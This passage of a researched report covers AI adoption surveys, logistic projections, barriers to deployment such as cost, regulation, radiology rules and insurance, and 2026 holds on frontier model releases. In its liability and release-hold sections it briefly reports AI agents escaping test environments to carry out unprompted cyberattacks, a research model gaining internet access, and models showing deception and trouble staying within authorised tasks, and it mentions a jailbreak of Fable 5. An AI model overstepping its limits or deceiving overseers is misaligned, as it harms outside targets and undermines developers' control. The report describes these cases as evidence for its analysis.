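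| US workforce employed at firms that use any AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Firms using AI in four rich countries, according to executives | published Feb 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Survey respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Benaich |

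Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count every firm equally and others weight firms by their number of employees. In a town with nine shops of four employees each and one factory with 400, where only the factory uses AI, 10% of firms use AI but 92% of workers have an employer that does, even if most of them never use it themselves. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

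Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. But weighting by employment only raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, and the executives' figure, weighted the same way for about the same time, is 78%. Something else must account for the other 46 points. Allen suggests that people who have filled in the Census form for years may take "use" to mean something substantial, and that senior managers feel pressure to say they are using AI. Executives may also know more, since about one in ten Census respondents doesn't know whether the firm uses AI.

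Ramp's data record payments, so they don't rely on self-reports. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result when it says more than half of all businesses use AI, because the index covers only businesses in Ramp's records. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. McKinsey's figure is skewed heavily towards big organisations, with 36% of respondents working at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

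The Census series is probably the best measure of whether AI is spreading across the economy, because it is representative and frequent. Its low level doesn't matter for tracking change as long as the questions stay the same.

### How much they use it

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI had it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds of these firms used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take over any tasks. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced their employment.

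In 23% of firms, workers used AI for tasks such as writing, analysing documents and looking things up, while 18% of firms had adopted it for a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that some workers use AI without their firm formally adopting it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it for tasks.

Time spent using AI is another measure of depth. In a survey that Allen reports, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

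These figures on depth come mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, before this autumn's stronger models, and may already be too low. They are also little help in comparing countries, because the executives' 69% combines four rich countries, and firms in all four can buy the same subscriptions.

AI use in the United States varies a good deal by firm size and industry. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys up to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. In May 2026, the share of firms using AI was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail.

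### When would half of firms use AI?

We can apply the logistic curve to the Census series. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.7% in the period ending 28 December 2025 to 21.7% in the period ending 28 June 2026. If we assume that every firm will eventually use AI, the ceiling K is 100%.

1. In December the ratio of users to non-users was 17.7 to 82.3, or 0.215. In June it was 21.7 to 78.3, or 0.277.
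2. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.537 and −1.283. The difference is 0.254 in half a year, so r is about 0.51 per year.
3. At 50% the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Getting from −1.283 to zero at 0.51 a year takes about two and a half years.
4. At 90% the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is 2.197. Getting there takes nearly seven years.

So half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2028, and 90% in 2033. Later readings give earlier dates. The share of firms using AI rose from 19.8% on 5 April to 24.6% on 4 October, which gives an r of 0.56. At that rate, it would take two more years to reach half of firms and about six to reach 90%.

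This is only an illustration, because choosing other dates from the same table changes the result. Each row below covers 26 weeks, and the years are counted from the second reading.

| First reading | Second reading | r per year | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7% (28 Dec) | 21.7% (28 June) | 0.51 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 18.9% (25 Jan) | 21.8% (26 July) | 0.36 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| 17.5% (8 Feb) | 22.4% (9 Aug) | 0.62 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
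| 19.8% (5 April) | 24.6% (4 Oct) | 0.56 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 19.5% (3 May) | 25.0% (1 Nov, reworded question) | 0.64 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

The second and third rows start only two weeks apart, but their times to reach 90% differ by four years, mostly because of sampling noise.

The ceiling, meaning the share of firms that will ever use AI, is also a guess. If it is only 60%, the April and October readings imply that AI would take nearly three years to reach half of firms and would never reach 90%. We can't tell where the ceiling is from two readings, because curves with low and high ceilings look much alike early on. The series also counts light and heavy users alike, so even 90% adoption would not mean that AI had transformed the economy.

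The estimated growth rate is more robust than the dates. Under the old question, adoption rose from 3.7% to about 10% in roughly two years, which also gives an r of about 0.5. The pace was nearly the same despite the different wording and level. So far, American firms are adopting AI roughly as a logistic curve would predict, with no sign of a stall.

### What would count as a stall?

AI adoption has stalled if its growth stops, or nearly stops, well below any plausible ceiling and stays that way while the technology keeps improving. A low adoption rate alone doesn't show this, because diffusion may just be slow. If 25% of firms used AI four years after ChatGPT's release, it would have spread to those firms in less time than most technologies in Comin and Hobijn's history took to arrive in the average country.

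A short dip in AI adoption is not enough to show that it has stalled. In September 2025 Apollo, an investment firm, published a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the new question, the share was around 30% by February 2026 and above 40% by October.

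If adoption follows the curve and r stays near 0.56, about 36% of firms should be using AI by October 2027. A share still at 27% or 28% by then would be good evidence that adoption had stopped following the curve, provided that the Bureau had not changed its question.

Firms' expectations can help explain changes in AI adoption. The Census Bureau also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months, and TechInformed (2026) reports a government paper that compares the answers with what happened. In late 2023, firms expected the share of users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were much more accurate by the end of 2025, when over 20% expected to be using AI and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. If firms started to fall well short of their plans again, cost, legal trouble or a lack of skilled staff might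 be blocking them. If their plans shrank, the more likely explanation would be that they had tried AI and didn't want more of it.

The depth of AI use could stall even as the headline adoption rate kept rising. The share of firms using AI might climb to 60% while most of them stayed at three functions and an hour or two a week. The same pattern has occurred in poor countries with one technology after another. To detect such a stall, the Census Bureau would have to repeat its longer questions regularly, and so far it has asked the full set about the 15 functions only once.

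None of these surveys would show whether developers were withholding their strongest systems. If developers stopped releasing such systems tomorrow, the Census figure could still rise for years.

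## What could stall the deployment of transformative AI?

The main forces that could stall deployment are cost, rules on particular uses, liability and public opposition. These can hold back even a model that its developer wants to sell. Developers can also withhold a model by choice or on a government's orders, as happened in 2026. American firms were still adopting AI at a steady pace in the autumn of 2026, so the adoption figures show no sign of a stall yet.

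### Cost

A model can be good enough to do a job but too expensive to use. If an AI agent needs $5,000 of computing to check a contract that a lawyer would check for $500, clients will keep hiring the lawyer.

That kind of gap closes quickly. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power and better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability to about a third. Together, these cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. The price customers pay for a given benchmark score has fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of five to ten a year in one analysis and thirteen in another, partly because developers compete on price.

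If a task costs C to run and is worth V, and the cost falls by a factor g each year, AI becomes worth using after T years:

T = ln(C/V) / ln(g)

For the contract, C/V is 10, so the wait is about 20 months if costs fall fourfold a year and 11 months if they fall thirteenfold. Even a task that costs a thousand times what it is worth becomes affordable in five years at the slower rate. Cost alone could hold back a fixed capability for decades only if these trends broke down, which is possible because the data on running costs cover less than a decade.

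But the best models keep improving, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced ones may need far more computing and that some users will have to pay for them anyway. A bank can't defend itself with last year's cheap model if attackers are using this year's expensive one, and both sides may keep spending more. Cost could then leave a lasting gap between rich and poor users, even as everyone's AI improves.

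A shortage of chips or electricity limits how much AI anyone can run. A developer with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and doing its own research. It might delay a release, ration access or raise prices, so a shortage can block both release and adoption. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that much of the new computing power will go to AI research and simulations instead of to customers. A developer short of cash might put customers first instead.

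### Rules on uses

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that regulates AI by what people do with it. Its strictest rules, short of outright bans, cover "high-risk" systems. These are systems for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The high-risk rules don't stop a developer from releasing a general chatbot in Europe. They make it harder to sell or use the same model for hiring, so they block adoption in particular places. (The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.)

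The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, which is sixteen months and a year later than originally planned, respectively. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

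The Council of the EU gave final approval to the postponement in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly delayed its requirements. That complaint seems fair if the aim was to lighten the burden. But the episode also suggests that such rules can give way under political pressure. Politicians who talked about protecting Europe's competitiveness postponed them before they had restricted anyone.

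### What happened in radiology

Rules written long before today's AI have done more to slow its adoption than newer ones. Radiology is a clear example, because capable software arrived early and cost almost nothing to run.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It was free, ran on a single consumer graphics card and took less than a second per scan. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

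Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists reality is far more complicated* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology devices on the American market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the last year. But most of them assist a doctor, partly because of the approval rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, accepts an assistive tool if it performs as well as one already on the market. A tool that works without a doctor must also recognise and reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, an eye-disease screener that met this standard, accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it needs two sharp photographs of the back of the eye. A maker that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so the software in hospitals lags behind the best available.

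The FDA's caution is reasonable. Once no doctor checks the scans, a single software fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Some of what looks like regulatory delay also happened because the software wasn't ready. Mousa also reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Among makers of 2024 models who disclosed their number of test sites, 38% had used only one.

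Payment has mattered at least as much as approval. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Radiologists got $7 extra per screening if they used it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

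Today's tools are much better, but few have a permanent billing code. *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Lauren Nicola, who explains that Medicare already pays for finding lung nodules when it pays for a chest scan, so it won't pay again for an algorithm that finds them. *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) summarises a report by the data company MedScout, which also concludes that payment decides which imaging tools spread. MedScout has a commercial interest in the field, but the mammogram case supports its conclusion. A seven-dollar payment led radiologists to use a bad tool in three quarters of screenings, while by one estimate only 48% of radiologists used any AI in 2024.

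Medicare is starting to make exceptions. In August 2026 it agreed to pay hospitals extra when they use one AI tool to pick out urgent cases from body scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

Even perfect software would have left radiologists with plenty to do. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on work such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI took over all of the interpreting, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. Demand could easily absorb that. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, results came back faster and doctors ordered more scans, and the American imaging rate rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. With 1.6 times as many scans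 and 0.64 times the work on each, radiologists would work 2% more hours than before. (This assumes that their other tasks grow in line with the number of scans. The 36% is also old, and a radiologist who reads scans from home probably spends much more of the day interpreting.)

*Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first regulatory clearance anywhere for AI that closes a breast-screening case without a radiologist looking at it. The clearance covers only organised screening in the EU, and only scans that the software classes as clearly normal. Vara puts the normal share of screening mammograms at about 97%, so the potential saving is large. Constantin notes that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

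Regulators are further behind on newer AI. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for advice on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that badly judged rules could let foreign competitors take the lead in medical AI.

Nine years after CheXNet, hospitals still use such software mostly as an aid. The barriers limited which uses companies could sell it for and what hospitals could do with it, and affected whether anyone would pay for it, but they didn't stop anyone from building or publishing a model.

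### Who pays when AI causes harm

If an AI system misses a tumour, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Buyers who can't tell which of them would have to pay have good reason to wait. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. If the groups succeeded, hospitals would have less to fear from adopting the devices, but some developers might decide not to sell them for medical use.

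Businesses normally deal with such worries by buying insurance, which replaces an unknown loss with a known premium. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI by default because nothing in them excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" models that can create content such as text, images or code. Insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that their use may not become clear until customers renew their policies.

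Insurers fear many claims arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of an error that costs $1 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same model and the errors come from one shared fault. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs far more capital to survive a loss that large, and it has little history of AI losses from which to estimate how likely one is.

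Some malpractice insurers already cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed. Mousa argues that without malpractice cover, hospitals can't afford to let an algorithm sign reports. The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by promising to reimburse clinics for the software's errors, provided the clinics follow the instructions exactly.

It is too early to say that insurers are blocking AI across the economy. Most policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Doyle has an interest in opposing broad exclusions because Marsh earns its money by arranging cover. But some British insurers are already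 adding explicit AI cover to their policies, according to *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (Law360). Insurers took a similar course with hacking about twenty years ago, when they excluded it from standard policies and built a fast-growing business in separate ones.

Insurance speeds adoption when a buyer can get cover at a price that reflects how carefully it uses the AI. The insurer can make tests, monitoring or human review a condition of cover, much as a regulator would. Insurance slows adoption when insurers exclude the risk because they can't price it. Cheap cover without conditions might produce the fastest adoption, but it would also weaken the buyer's incentive to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

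Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that insurers have the most potential to help with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. Customers punish a firm for selling them a bad product, but they have less reason to punish it for harming strangers. Liability doesn't fully solve the problem, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear on its own and suggests requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised insurer they own jointly.

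Without such a mandate, liability restrains a hospital's use of AI much more than a developer's. A hospital needs its insurer's agreement before it lets software diagnose patients, but a developer can use a new model for its own research without asking any customer's insurer. This internal use can still harm outsiders. According to Saini, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction.

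### Public opposition and an "AI Chernobyl"

Many Americans would like AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So far these worries have not kept people from using AI, and the share of American firms using it rose over the summer of 2026.

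Public opinion matters more where a small group can block a project. A town that refuses permission for a data centre can delay it even if most of the country wants it built. Unlike a hospital's billing rules, local opposition can also affect an AI developer's research, because that research runs in data centres too. But the developer can look for another site, so opposition would have to succeed in many places at once to stall deployment.

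A disaster might stall deployment. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that one large AI accident, for example in critical infrastructure or biotechnology, could destroy public trust in AI as reactor accidents did for nuclear power. It cites statistics linking Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

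Those percentages probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had been deferring and cancelling reactors since 1974, so part of the decline would have happened anyway. Opponents of nuclear power also had many chances to stop it, because every reactor needed a new site and years of construction. More than a billion people already use AI, and some of them would defend it. But a government could order a company to switch off an online service within a day. The company would lose its customers but might keep using the model in-house. Copies of open-weight models would survive any such order.

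The agent escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed did not interrupt the rise in adoption, but they were far smaller than the accident CNAS has in mind. Trout argues that developers may do too little to prevent a large accident because the whole industry would lose public trust, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the damage.

### Which of these could last for decades?

Cost will probably be the first obstacle to ease, at least for any fixed level of capability, because developers who cut prices win customers. Insurers will probably drop most of their AI exclusions next, within some years, because an insurer that learns to price AI risks can take business from one that refuses to cover them. They will likely keep excluding catastrophic losses, as they still exclude nuclear accidents from ordinary home policies.

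The EU's postponement suggests that restrictions on AI use weaken fastest where users face foreign competition. But hospitals lose few patients to foreign hospitals, even those that use more AI, so licensing, payment rules and professional roles could keep AI in an assisting position for decades in medicine, and perhaps in law, schools and public administration. Where no such rules apply, machines can take over the work quickly. Mousa reports that they make 94% of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

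Public opposition can also last for decades, as it did with nuclear power in Germany, but it stalls deployment only in the countries that share it. China went on building reactors while the West stopped. Germany could replace nuclear electricity with coal or gas, but a country that turned away from AI would have no obvious substitute for it in its economy or armed forces, so it would probably come under more pressure to reverse course than Germany did.

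A lasting stall would therefore most likely be uneven, with AI doing much of the work in software and advertising while hospitals and courts supervised it closely. AI developers would be among the least affected, since they need no FDA clearance, billing code or malpractice policy to use a new model for AI research. Shortages of chips, electricity or data centres would limit that research directly, but a developer could still give its own researchers priority over its customers.

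## What happened when frontier models were held back in 2026?

Cost, regulation and liability mostly limit customers' use of models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government also held back models several times, and these episodes are the best evidence so far of how withholding release works in practice. Most of the holds ended within months, and developers' own staff generally kept using the models while the public couldn't.

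### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems, which it had never done before an internal launch, according to its *System Card* (2026). Staff then found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

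On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic let them use the model only for cybersecurity and offered up to $100 million in free usage. It wanted defenders to fix their software before other developers had similar models. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, expected other developers to have them in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

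Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to by withholding Mythos Preview. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require the hold, so Anthropic could end it at any time. Meanwhile, Anthropic acknowledged in a separate risk assessment that its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and other work.

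Anthropic's 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities after about a month. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious, and 90.6% were real. A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws before it ends, and people fixed them much more slowly than the model found them. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. The usual 90-day window for fixing a reported bug was still open, so 75 probably understates how many they will fix in time.

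On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough. The safeguards may have been finished that week, but outsiders could not have predicted the release date from what the company was publishing.

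Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched both on the same day, but released Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. They differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a Fable user asked about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the classifiers passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public therefore got most of the capability in June, while the hacking capabilities that had prompted the hold stayed on limited release.

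### The government's order against Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The evening before, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A formal order followed late that afternoon, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

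Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained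 to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic about the release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. These reasons don't fit together very well, because a better classifier on Fable would fix a bypass in the public product but wouldn't keep a foreign group out of the restricted version.

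Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request for the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over such findings, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

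Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had done nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's reaction was out of proportion, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Export-control specialists doubted that the order was lawful, since customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't cover remote access.

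Anthropic seems to have the better argument on the technical question. But almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the government hasn't published its own assessment.

The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the returned model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

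The order required Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, to stop using the two models. None of the other holds on release is known to have restricted use inside the developer. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether its American employees kept using the models.

### GPT-5.6 comes out in stages

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was offline. On 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the small preview to the government's request. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI objected to this sort of process becoming the default because it keeps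 the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

The hold lasted 13 days. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the model, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the preview. The model must therefore have been at least six weeks old when it was released to the public.

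It isn't clear who decided. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that no permission was "required or granted" and citing an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. Yet in the week of the Fable order, an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread. A developer that had just watched a rival's product disappear in one evening would be taking a risk if it treated a request as optional.

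GPT-5.6 also suggests that Glasswing's head start was shorter than Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, while producing about a third as much text. That was 80 days after Glasswing began, and Graham's most pessimistic guess had been six months. (It was one benchmark, though, and Sol did not manage to build a complete browser attack on its own in OpenAI's tests.)

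### Astra is late and Model 2 stays inside

By mid-August the developers themselves were slowing releases. OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Altman also said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. OpenAI always intended to release Astra, as Axios noted in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The model was evidently out by October, when AFP reported that an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809.

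OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal's sources described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Unlike the earlier decisions, such as Anthropic's choice to hold back Mythos Preview because of what criminals might do with it, this one was about what the model might do by itself. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

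Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use but customers can't buy, is the closest case to a real stall. In a risk report on 14 August, Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. According to the figures the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capabilities index, or about one month of progress at the usual rate. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

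Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full set of general skills. If so, Anthropic's description of Model 2 as exploratory is also fairly believable. But a model that is unusually good at AI research and otherwise unremarkable is the kind that matters most if the worry is about successors built in private. The developer would gain a lot from using such a model, even though customers would lose little without it.

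### Pausing the work itself

OpenAI also briefly stopped some training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, as well as before release.

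Anthropic disagreed in August, arguing that a pause was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By November it was less firm, and a spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The two training pauses were shorter than most of the holds on release, and the first was only partial. A training pause also doesn't necessarily stop staff from using finished models to write code or plan experiments. Still, anyone worried about AI building ever stronger AI out of sight has more reason to value OpenAI's eleven days without frontier training than the 105 days without a public Mythos model, because withholding a release doesn't stop a company from training stronger models.

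### How long the holds lasted

| What was held back | Who decided | Who kept access | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, before any announcement | Anthropic | Staff and a few early testers | 24 February to 7 April | 42 days |
| Mythos Preview, during Glasswing | Anthropic | Staff and about 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | 7 April to 9 June, when Fable 5 came out | 63 days |
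| Fable 5 | US government | Possibly American staff | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies and presumably staff | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| Astra | OpenAI | Presumably staff | Mid-August to October at the latest | Two and a half months at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unknown | Shelved by 28 September; successor out in mid-November | About seven weeks until the successor |
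| Model 2 | Anthropic | Staff | In use by mid-July; no release planned in August | Open-ended |

The first two rows add up to 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos and the first public model of its family, the best-documented delay of the year. This is how long people outside Anthropic waited for any model of that class. The wait for the specific model released may have been shorter, because Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models and Anthropic has not said when it first used the newer one internally. If staff got Mythos 5 in May, for example, the public waited only a few weeks for it.

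Hardly any of this was a stall in the sense of a lasting state, because better public models followed each hold. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and rated the hacking skills of that model and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, as at least equal to those of Mythos 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview once their free usage ran out.

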